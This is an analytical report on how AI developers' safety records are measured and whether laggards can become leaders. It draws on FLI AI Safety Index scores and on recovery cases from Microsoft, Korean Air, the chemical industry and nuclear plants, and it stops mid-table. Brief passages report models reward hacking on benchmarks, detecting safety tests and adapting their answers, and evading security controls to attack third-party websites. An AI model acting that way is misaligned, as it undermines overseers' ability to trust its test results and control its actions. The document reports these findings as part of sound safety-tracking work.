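# Can AI developers with poor safety records become safety leaders? How the records change and how outsiders can track them

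## What a developer's safety record consists of

The companies that build advanced AI models differ in how carefully they test, restrict and report on them. One well-known comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In July 2026, its panel of seven outside experts graded nine developers. Anthropic came first with a C+, a score of 2.66 on a scale that runs to 4.3, and the institute wrote that even the strongest performers remain "far from meeting adequate safety expectations". A developer can therefore lead its field in safety and still fall short of an adequate standard, so "safety leader" needs a clear definition before anyone can say whether a developer with a poor record can become one.

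Someone who says that a developer has become a leader may mean that it has improved on its own past, that it has overtaken its rivals, or that it has reached an adequate standard. Alibaba shows how a developer can overtake rivals without improving. In the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, Alibaba scored 0.98 and came last of eight, behind xAI at 1.17 and DeepSeek at 1.02. By July 2026 Alibaba had slipped to 0.87, but xAI had fallen to 0.65 and DeepSeek to 0.47. Alibaba rose from eighth place to sixth with a lower score than before. (The July panel weighed two more indicators than the December panel, so a drop of 0.11 may mean little. It is certainly no sign of progress.)

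Meta's case is more favourable, but less so than its rise in rank suggests. Of the eight developers in both editions, only Meta raised its score, from 1.10 to 1.32, and it moved from sixth to fourth. It would have come fourth even with its old score, because Z.ai and xAI, which had been ahead of it, both fell below 0.9. By contrast, Google DeepMind's score rose from 1.76 in July 2025 to 2.08 in December, but it ranked third both times.

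Adequacy is harder to define, because it needs a standard that stays fixed while the field changes. The institute asks its panel to grade against absolute standards, but each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. A legal duty or a developer's own published limits on risk could serve as the standard instead. None of these is generally accepted, so anyone who calls a developer's practice adequate has to say which standard they are using. The terms "safety leader" and "safety laggard" require only a comparison between developers. A leader's record is among the best of its period, and a laggard's is well below the best.

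### The developers and the documents they publish

Nine developers matter here, the same nine that the institute graded in July 2026.

- Anthropic, an American company, makes the Claude models and came first in both 2025 editions of the index as well as in July 2026.
- OpenAI, also American, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it.
- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models.
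- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, makes the Muse models and earlier made Llama.
- xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and makes the Grok models.
- Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models.
- Alibaba, the Chinese commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models.
- DeepSeek, from Hangzhou in China, is known for capable models that anyone can download.
- Mistral, a French company, is Europe's leading developer and had the lowest score of the nine.

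SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, and the business was renamed SpaceXAI in July, as Engadget reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). This report uses the name xAI throughout because that name appears in most of the evidence.

Some of these developers release "open-weight" models, publishing the numerical settings that determine how the models respond. Users can then run and alter the models on their own machines. This matters for a safety record because the developer cannot recall a released model or restore a safeguard that a user has removed.

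An outsider can start judging any of the nine developers by reading four kinds of document. The first is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities are dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first developer adopted one that September. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published by December 2025.

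Most frameworks work in roughly the same way. The developer picks a threat, such as help with building a biological weapon, and describes the level of capability at which a model would make that threat serious. It then tests its models against that threshold, ideally in a way that draws out everything they can do. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer promises stronger protection against theft of the model and tighter limits on its use. METR also found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. xAI's framework had conditions for halting deployment but not for halting development. METR counted any such clause, however vague.

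The system card, or model card, is a report that a developer publishes with a particular model, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. It is closer to the facts than a framework, but the developer usually ran the tests and always chose what to include. A third-party report comes from a body that the developer does not run. Its value depends on who paid for the work and who could have stopped its publication. The Future of Life Institute found much to criticise on both counts. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered payment for outside testing, and other developers disclosed little about whether their testers were free to publish. An incident report describes an event in which a model or product did harm or nearly did. The developer may write one, but so may a victim, a journalist or a lawyer in a court filing, and their reasons for writing are very different.

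### Four layers of a record

A developer's safety record has four parts: what the developer promises, what it does internally, how its models behave, and what harm results. These parts differ in who can see them and how far outsiders can trust what they see.

| Layer | Who can observe it | How fast it can change | How easily a developer can fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | Anyone | Within a day | Very easily |
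| Internal practice | Staff, and outsiders whom the developer lets in | Over months, though cuts can be quick | Easily, until an insider or auditor contradicts it |
| Model behaviour | Anyone with access to the model | With each new model or update | With difficulty, if outsiders choose the tests |
| Harm | Victims, courts, journalists, authorities | Slowly, and often with a delay before it is visible | Hard to fake, easier to conceal |

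A developer's promises can change quickly, as DeepSeek's recently did. In July 2026 it had no published framework, and the panel gave it an F in that part of the index. On 3 December it published a risk-management policy on its website, as Yicai Global reported in *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it sorts unreleased models into three tiers. DeepSeek may publish the weights of a model in the lowest tier, L1, once the model has passed a safety assessment. A model that matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight models falls into L2, and one that matches the best models of any kind falls into L3. A new ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the release of L2 and L3 weights. An L3 release also requires an assessment showing a sufficient margin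 between the remaining risk and DeepSeek's red lines.

This is much more specific than a general pledge, and it gives outsiders something to hold DeepSeek to. Still, the tiers depend on what other developers have released, so a model could drop from L2 to L1 because a rival had released a stronger one. The committee's members come from DeepSeek's own departments, with outside experts only by invitation, and the written records required for an L3 release are internal. Outsiders will see which models DeepSeek releases but may never learn whether the committee refused one. A developer that didn't intend to follow such a policy could publish the same words. Developers can also weaken their promises later. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own.

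Internal practices are the part of a safety record that outsiders most want to know about and see least. They include which tests a developer runs before its own staff start using a model, who can stop a release, how well the developer guards its models against theft, and what happens to employees who object. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot assess spending on the security of model weights, because companies rarely disclose it, and that it has to take official company reports as truthful. Much of the information that does become public comes from the developers themselves. For example, DeepSeek says that it carries out safety assessments and adversarial testing throughout development, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. Nobody outside the company can check this claim, though it may well be true.

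Even so, evidence of what a developer does in practice is sometimes embarrassing to the developer, which makes it more believable. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished their work only after "some period of broad internal use" of the model. The panel found that Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy on paper but was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, so the policy alone would have given an outsider the wrong impression of the company.

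Access to this layer was widening at the end of 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. OpenAI had also agreed to what the blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, called "at least some form of embedded evaluators". Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. How much either arrangement adds will depend on what the auditors and evaluators are allowed to publish.

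Anyone with access to a model can test its behaviour, so outsiders no longer have to take the developer's word for it. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a public tracker of 17 benchmarks that the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model cheats by getting a good score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, did best on a test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time. Each result therefore covers only one model on one test, and a claim about the developer needs results from several models and several tests. Gray Swan says it pays for its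 public evaluations itself and controls the findings, although it also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose open models did poorly on the tracker.

Good behaviour on a test can mislead too. A developer can train a model on material close to a known benchmark, and a model may pass a test for dangerous capabilities because it is weak. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. According to The Decoder's reporting, as summarised on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page, OpenAI has said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. If so, test results will become harder to interpret as models improve, even when nobody at the developer intends to deceive.

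The other layers of the record are supposed to prevent harm, which is the hardest layer to manipulate. The July panel marked xAI down for reports that its Grok models had produced sexualised images of minors on a large scale, and one reviewer pointed to a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. The panel also considered a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, in which his family alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. A safety record should separate jury findings from allegations, which are much weaker evidence.

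Harm is also a slow and uneven measure. Cases reach court long after the conduct that led to them, so they may reflect safeguards that the developer has since replaced. A developer with few users will have few victims even if its safeguards are poor. Disclosure can also make a developer look worse than one that had the same kind of incident and kept quiet. The Business Times' *China's top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models* recounts that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI themselves reported that their models had evaded security controls and attacked third-party websites.

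A developer can be strong in one layer of its safety record and weak in another. In July, xAI had a published framework and Alibaba had none, but xAI got an F for current harms while reviewers called Alibaba's benchmark performance "stronger than expected". In November, Alibaba withheld the weights of the full version of its flagship model and said it had removed material on offensive cyberattacks from the training data, according to *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards* (Singh, 2026). Anyone can confirm that the weights are missing, but the only evidence for the claim about training data is Alibaba's own statement.

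### Start dates, dated evidence and missing information

Whether a developer has improved depends on the start date. DeepSeek scored 0.37 in the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), 1.02 that December and 0.47 in July 2026. Its latest score is slightly higher than in summer 2025 but less than half what it was that December. Whether Google DeepMind improved or declined also depends on which of those two dates is used. Anyone tracking these records should therefore choose a start date before looking at the results and use it for every developer. May 2024 is a defensible choice because companies made the Seoul commitments then, which provided common promises to check.

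Each piece of evidence also needs a date, and often more than one. The July 2026 index uses evidence gathered up to 3 June, so its statement that DeepSeek had no framework was correct when the institute published it but out of date by December. For an incident, the tracker should note when it happened, when it became public and which model was involved. Otherwise a lawsuit filed this year over a model from two years ago will look like a new failure.

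Missing information is the biggest problem in judging a safety record. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese developers between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The firm found published safety results for the specific model in only 31 cases, and no safety disclosure at all in 813. The companies could have tested those models privately, so the figures, though strong evidence of what Chinese developers publish, are weak evidence of what they do. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable count for American developers.

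Recording such cases as unknown rather than bad is sensible, but a grading panel has trouble doing this because it has to give some grade. In July the panel gave Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral an F for risk assessment because it had found little or nothing to assess. The institute itself says it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and a reader who sees only the table can't tell whether an F reflects missing evidence or a documented failure.

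When a developer publishes nothing about a practice, it seems fairer to count the silence against its openness and leave the entry for the practice blank, with a note of who asked and when. Silence is some evidence of a poor result, particularly when someone has asked directly, because a developer with a good test result can easily publish it and usually will. The institute sent all nine developers a survey in April 2026, and xAI, which had answered for earlier editions, did not reply. But companies also keep quiet for legal, commercial and security reasons, and Chinese developers work under rules that mostly concern applications and do not require them to publish risk assessments of their models. The exception is information that the law requires. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a missing framework counts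 as a failure for any developer the law covers.

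## How companies in other industries recovered from poor safety records

AI safety frameworks are too recent for any developer to have shown a lasting recovery. In older industries, Microsoft, Korean Air, American chemical makers and the owners of American nuclear plants all set out to repair poor safety records, and outsiders have had decades to observe the results.

### Microsoft's software security

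By the end of 2001, computer worms and viruses, including Code Red, Nimda and "I Love You", had given Microsoft a reputation for insecure software. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, then chairman and chief software architect, emailed all staff about "Trustworthy Computing". He wrote that when Microsoft had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". In *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012), Microsoft named the attacks as the reason for the change.

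Outsiders had some reason to doubt Gates. Cherry's *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (2002) noted that this was Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but gave it a better chance than the others because it came from the top of the company. Within days of the memo, Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) explained how to judge the company's progress by what it achieved.

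Microsoft then planned to have 7,000 of its programmers stop development in February 2002 for security training, according to a USENIX conference slide that cites the New York Times. From 2004, the company required its main product teams to follow the Security Development Lifecycle, a series of checks that starts with modelling likely attacks at the design stage and ends with a security review before release.

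The early results were good. Jeff Jones, a security director at Microsoft, counted 66 vulnerabilities disclosed in the first year of Windows Vista, against 119 in the first year of Windows XP, which had come out just before the memo. This was Microsoft's own count, and it gives trivial and disastrous flaws equal weight. But Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing* reported that, ten years after the memo, security experts inside and outside Microsoft agreed that Windows had become much harder to break into.

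The relapse became public in 2023. That May and June, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese state got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that investigated major cyber incidents for the US government. The hackers had forged login tokens with a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and had meant to retire in March 2021. Microsoft stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021 after a large outage, but it had not finished an automatic replacement system or set up an alert for old keys.

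Other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, but only because it had paid extra for more detailed logs. In September 2023, Microsoft published a probable explanation of the theft. It soon found that it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation, but did not correct the error for six months. The board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate", quoted the 2002 memo and concluded that the company had drifted away from it. The board also suggested that Microsoft consider delaying new features until security had substantially improved, which is close to what Gates had told his staff 22 years earlier.

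Microsoft launched a security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. In May 2024 it expanded the programme and tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security. It's hard to tell from outside how well this has worked. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the review board's members in January 2025, before they had published any follow-up. In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into government agencies and companies.

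It is fair to call Microsoft's 2023 failure a relapse, because Gates had meant his rule to cover every kind of software, including web services. But the improvement had been clearest in Windows, and the failure was in the login systems of the cloud business, which had grown up later. Microsoft seems to have kept its discipline best in the products where it first learned it, so a good record in one product line was a poor guide to another.

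### Korean Air

Korean Air, South Korea's largest airline, had three fatal crashes in under two and a half years. In August 1997, one of its Boeing 747s hit a hill on the approach to Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. Two of its cargo planes crashed in 1999, one in Shanghai in April and the other near London Stansted in December, killing 12 people in total.

Much of the pressure to change came from outside. After the Shanghai crash, Delta Air Lines suspended its sale of seats on Korean Air's flights. South Korea's president publicly criticised the airline's management, and its founder gave up the chairmanship the same month. In 2000 the airline hired David Greenberg, a former Delta executive, to run its flight operations, and he overhauled pilot training. The US Federal Aviation Administration also put pressure on the Korean government by downgrading its rating of the country's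 aviation oversight in August 2001. It restored the rating that December after reforms.

No one died in a crash of a Korean Air aircraft for more than two decades after Stansted. A shorter run would have meant much less. The airline had three fatal crashes in the 1990s, or 0.3 a year. If crashes come at random at that rate, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−0.3*t*), which is 22% for five years and 5% for ten. So in 2004 an observer with only the crash record to go on could not have ruled out luck. Over twenty years the chance falls to about one in 400. (Flying also became safer almost everywhere in this period, so the airline can't take credit for the whole improvement.)

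Malcolm Gladwell's book *Outliers* (2008) popularized a cultural explanation of the crashes. He argued that Korean culture taught junior pilots to defer to the captain, so they hinted at danger when they should have spoken plainly. The US investigation of the Guam crash partly supports this. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the captain had flown the approach badly and that the other two crew members had failed to monitor and challenge him.

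But the investigators of the Guam crash also blamed the captain's fatigue, the airline's inadequate training and the American authorities' decision to restrict a low-altitude warning system there. Co-pilots in other countries have also failed to speak up. American airlines began training crews to challenge their captains around 1980, after accidents that involved American and Dutch crews. Korean Air's pilots were still mostly Korean when its safety record recovered. National culture may have made the problem worse, but the airline fixed it with training and management, which other companies can copy.

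### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Microsoft and Korean Air are well known partly because they recovered, so they are poor evidence of how often companies recover. Results from a scheme that covers a whole industry are fairer evidence because they include the companies that fail to improve.

The main American chemical trade association created Responsible Care in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had collapsed after a series of accidents, above all the one at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people in 1984. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. But one of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

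King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether Responsible Care worked. This was possible because US law requires larger plants to report how much of each toxic chemical they release. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 took part in the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

To compare plants that release different chemicals, King and Lenox calculated each plant's toxicity-weighted emissions:

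*E* = Σ *w*ₑ × *e*

Here *e* is the number of pounds of a chemical that the plant released, and *w*ₑ is that chemical's toxicity weight. The weight is 1 divided by the size of accidental spill, in pounds, that triggers emergency action under federal rules. A pound of arsenic therefore counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. King and Lenox then estimated how much each plant would normally emit that year, given its size and branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. A firm improved if the average score of its plants, weighted by plant size, fell from one year to the next.

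Firms that joined the scheme were already dirtier than others in their branch of the industry, and in the main analysis they then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was not statistically significant in a stricter analysis that controlled for fixed differences between firms. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the scheme did harm, and more confident that it did not speed up members' improvement. They also acknowledged that members might have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

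The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Lenox attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). A chemical company could therefore report a large, real drop in its emissions while doing no better than firms that had made no commitments.

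King and Lenox also found that poor performers tended to improve faster than good ones over the following year. This may be because they had easier improvements left to make, or because managers and outsiders put more pressure on them. It may also be chance, since a plant that has an accidental release one year will usually look better the next. Someone who starts tracking a company in its worst year will probably see some recovery even if the company changes nothing.

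The evidence on accidents is more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that taking part in Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a cut of 69.3%. The size of the estimate depends heavily on how they adjusted for firms choosing whether to join. When they instead matched participants with similar non-participants, it fell to 0.66. Both estimates show fewer accidents among participants. A scheme could plausibly reduce accidents more than routine pollution, because accidents hurt the company itself while pollution mostly hurts other people.

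Responsible Care also seems to have helped the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to other firms after the industry set up the scheme. Limiting that harm was one of the scheme's purposes. The finding is a warning for outsiders, because membership may have reassured people about companies whose emissions were improving no faster than anyone else's.

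The association addressed the scheme's most obvious weakness in 2005 by making outside certification mandatory. But Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents in data from 1,136 facilities. An auditor can confirm that a company has a management system without making its plants any safer. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6% fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017 but gives no figure for non-members, so it cannot answer King and Lenox's question.

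### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

American nuclear utilities set up a much tougher scheme after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in March 1979. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams that include staff from other utilities to inspect each plant and rate its performance. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but a poor rating affects a plant's insurance, and INPO can take its concerns to the company's board, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Some members resisted INPO in its first five years, but it had more authority after the dispute.

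INPO also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can order a plant to shut down. This backing mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In 1988 the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric, sent the NRC a letter in which INPO's president, Zack Pate, had set out the plant's history (Austin, 1988).

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) found clear signs of decline at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in December 1984. A year later it gave the plant its lowest rating, category 5. The company wrote an improvement plan in 1985 and a more comprehensive one in 1986, and that autumn the rating rose to 4. On 31 March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. In September INPO put the plant back in category 5.

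Pate thought the company was treating a problem at its headquarters as the fault of the plant's operators. In August 1987 he told a committee of its board that any changes under the latest recovery plan were "not likely to be sustained". When INPO's inspectors reported more problems that October, the chief executive asked, in effect, whether they realised the company had just reorganised. Pate believed that a reorganisation solves little when the same people move to new positions.

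The company made much larger changes only once it could not run the plant without the NRC's permission. More than two years of private warnings from INPO had produced plans and a slightly better rating. By January 1988 the company had hired 29 outsiders for its nuclear organisation, 12 of them as managers or supervisors, and had put a veteran of the Navy's nuclear programme in charge of the site. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

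The NRC was sometimes less forceful. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1997), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the NRC had failed to make some operators fix long-standing problems promptly and that conditions at their plants had worsened as a result. GAO (1999) later reported that conditions across the industry had generally improved but that several plants had persistently performed poorly.

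The nuclear industry's own assessment is more favorable. NEI Nuclear Notes' *Safety Culture on Frontline* (2010), from the industry's lobby group, described American plants as "demonstrably safer" than before INPO, but acknowledged a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, when INPO had been inspecting American plants for more than twenty years, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten through most of the thickness of the reactor vessel's steel lid.

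### How often companies recover, and how fast

Nobody appears to have counted how many companies with poor safety records became safety leaders. The closest thing to a fair sample comes from the nuclear industry, because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) listed problem plants before anyone knew whether they would recover. In the late 1980s, the NRC named five sites that were shut down and needed substantial improvement: Browns Ferry, Sequoyah, Peach Bottom, Pilgrim and Rancho Seco.

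All five plants restarted at least one reactor, between two and six years after shutting down. Rancho Seco closed for good in 1989, when local voters rejected it, and the other four ran for decades. At least two of those four relapsed. The NRC placed a Browns Ferry reactor in 2011, and Pilgrim in 2015, in its lowest category for plants still allowed to operate. A plant only has to become acceptable to get permission to restart, so a restart doesn't show that its operator is one of the best.

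Later lists suggest similar recovery times. The NRC put Indian Point 3, in New York, on its "watch list" of problem plants in June 1993 and took it off in 1997 because it had improved, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *NRC Watch List Sits at 13* (1997). Thirteen other plants stayed on the list. In 2006, GAO found that the few plants under the NRC's closest supervision generally remained under it for long periods.

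The watch list was unreliable, though. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Effects of Nuclear Non-Regulation; Including Fire Protection* (2013) quotes GAO's finding that consultants had identified ten unlisted plants with indicators similar to those of listed plants. A recovery rate based on the list would leave out some plants that needed to recover.

These cases suggest that when a regulator or an important customer can stop a company's business, the company commonly recovers to an acceptable standard, in roughly two to six years. Later relapses are also common. When a company has only made a promise to its trade association, the pollution results from Responsible Care are a better guide. They suggest that a laggard will probably improve about as fast as other companies and so remain behind them. The cases don't show how often a laggard becomes a leader, but this is probably much less common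 than reaching an acceptable standard. These estimates are a starting point, to be revised as evidence about the particular company comes in.

All three recoveries followed outside pressure. Korean Air and Peach Bottom faced outsiders who could cost them a great deal of money, and both brought in senior people from other organisations. Microsoft was under pressure from customers and the press, and it stopped its programmers' work without an order from anyone. In each case outsiders could count at least some of the failures, whether crashes, software flaws or days a reactor stood idle. These conditions seem to have helped and may have been necessary, but they don't guarantee recovery. Companies that failed to recover may have had them too, and Peach Bottom had two years of outside pressure before it changed much.

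### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Former OpenAI employee David Robinson has also called for lessons from aviation and nuclear power, but the comparison has serious limits. Companies that close or are sold after a disaster leave no recovery to study, so the famous cases make turnarounds look more common than they are. The NRC's list reduces this bias, but it covers only five sites, all of which operated under a powerful regulator.

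AI also has few accidents that anyone can count. Air crashes are hard to hide, and American law requires chemical plants to report their emissions. King and Lenox wrote that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and AI is now one of them because nobody collects comparable yearly figures on the harm done by each developer's models. The most severe harms that safety frameworks address, such as a biological attack carried out with a model's help, should be so rare that a clean record over several years would prove even less than Korean Air's first five years did.

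AI models also change much faster than nuclear reactors. Peach Bottom restarted the same two reactors that the NRC had shut down, so inspectors could compare them before and after. AI developers replace their leading models within months, and a safeguard that worked on one model may fail on the next. By the time outsiders have enough evidence to judge a model, the developer may have stopped offering it. A developer can in principle improve faster than a nuclear operator because it does not have to rebuild a plant, but it can get worse just as quickly.

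Finally, the remedy that worked at Peach Bottom, keeping a reactor shut until the operator has changed, is not always available for AI. If the law allows, a regulator can stop a developer from offering a model through its own service, but it cannot shut down open-weight copies that people have already downloaded.

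## Comparing published safety grades from one year to the next

Outsiders have no yearly figures on harm, so they often rely on published grades to follow a developer over time. The best known are in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which has come out four times since December 2024. The July edition was still the latest on 4 December 2026. The two previous winter editions came out in the first half of December, so the July grades may soon be out of date.

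### How the index is made

Staff at the Future of Life Institute collect evidence on each developer from system cards, research papers, company policies, news reports and published test results, and email each developer a survey. For the July 2026 edition, they sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4) and information sharing (10). Existential safety covers a developer's plans for controlling future models that could match or exceed human abilities.

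The reviewers read the evidence on every indicator in a domain and then give each developer one letter for the whole domain, from A+ to F. They decide for themselves how much each indicator matters, and not every reviewer grades every domain. The institute turns the letters into numbers, averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averages the six domains:

*S* = (1/6) × Σ_d [ (1/*n*_d) × Σ_r *g*_rd ]

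Here *S* is the developer's overall score, *n*_d is the number of reviewers who graded domain *d*, and *g*_rd is the grade that reviewer *r* gave in that domain.

The six domains count equally, although some have many more indicators than others. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. If reviewers weighed all indicators within a domain equally, whistleblowing would make up 12.5% of the overall score, while a developer's record of major safety incidents would make up about 1.9%. Reviewers can correct for this, but their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they do.

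A developer can also earn a high average grade while facing a very serious allegation. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, pointed out that Anthropic led the July ranking while facing questions about a reported link between its technology and a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. The panel criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements" but still gave it a B- for current harms, the best grade in that domain. Military use was one of the domain's nine indicators.

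### The grades in all four editions

The first column comes from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) and the others from the three later reports. A dash means the edition did not cover the developer.

| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
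| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

The letter grades are a poor guide to how much a developer's score has changed. All thirty overall grades are consistent with giving each developer the highest letter whose value its score reaches, without rounding up. A C+ is worth 2.3, so a loss of 0.03 points was enough to move OpenAI from a C+ to a C in July 2026. (One passage of the July report still lists OpenAI at C+, but the scorecard and the website both list a C.) DeepSeek lost 0.55 points and went from a D to an F. The scorecard marks both changes with the same downward arrow.

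### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

Ranks exaggerate differences even more than letter grades do when scores are close together, as they were in the middle of the December 2025 table. xAI was fourth with 1.17 and Alibaba was eighth with 0.98, a difference of 0.19. Google DeepMind, in third, was 0.91 ahead of xAI. Meta was sixth, 0.07 behind xAI and 0.02 behind Z.ai in fifth.

A single reviewer can decide gaps that small. An F is worth 0 and a D- is worth 0.7. If one of five reviewers raises a developer's grade in a domain from F to D-, the developer's overall score goes up by 0.7 ÷ 5 ÷ 6, or 0.023. That would have been enough to close Meta's gap with Z.ai.

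| Developer | Change in score, December 2025 to July 2026 | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −0.01 | 1st, unchanged |
| OpenAI | −0.03 | 2nd, unchanged |
| Google DeepMind | −0.07 | 3rd, unchanged |
| Meta | +0.22 | 6th to 4th |
| Z.ai | −0.24 | 5th, unchanged |
| Alibaba | −0.11 | 8th to 6th |
| xAI | −0.52 | 4th to 7th |
| DeepSeek | −0.55 | 7th to 8th |

DeepSeek's score fell slightly more than xAI's, but DeepSeek dropped only one place because it was already near the bottom and Mistral entered below it. xAI had four rivals close behind. If xAI had kept its score of 1.17, Meta would still have passed it, leaving it fifth. So of the three places xAI lost, one was due to Meta's improvement and two were due to xAI's own decline.

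Meta's score of 1.32 is just under half of Anthropic's leading 2.66. If Meta gained 0.22 in every edition, it would need about six more editions, or three years, to reach Anthropic's present score. This calculation only illustrates the size of the gap, because one rise is far too little to extrapolate from.

Meta doubled its score between December 2024 and July 2026, from 0.65 to 1.32. Anthropic improved too, so Meta still trailed it by 1.34 points, down only slightly from 1.48.

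The domain grades show where the two companies moved.

| Domain | Meta, December 2025 | Meta, July 2026 | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D+ | D | D- |
| Current harms | D+ | D- | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C- | D+ | D |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | D+ | D | F |
| Information sharing | D- | D+ | C | D |

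Meta improved in four domains and got worse in current harms. xAI did not improve in any. Its current-harms grade was already an F, which covers every score below 0.7, so the grade could not fall further. The July panel counted reports of sexualised images against xAI, but these can have lowered its overall score only slightly. Even a drop from the top of the F range to zero would account for only 0.12 of the 0.52 that xAI lost overall.

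### Could something else explain the changes?

A score can change because the developer changed, or because the institute measured it differently. The institute has altered the index in every edition.

| Edition | Developers | Indicators | Reviewers | Developers that answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | xAI, Z.ai |
| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 | OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai |
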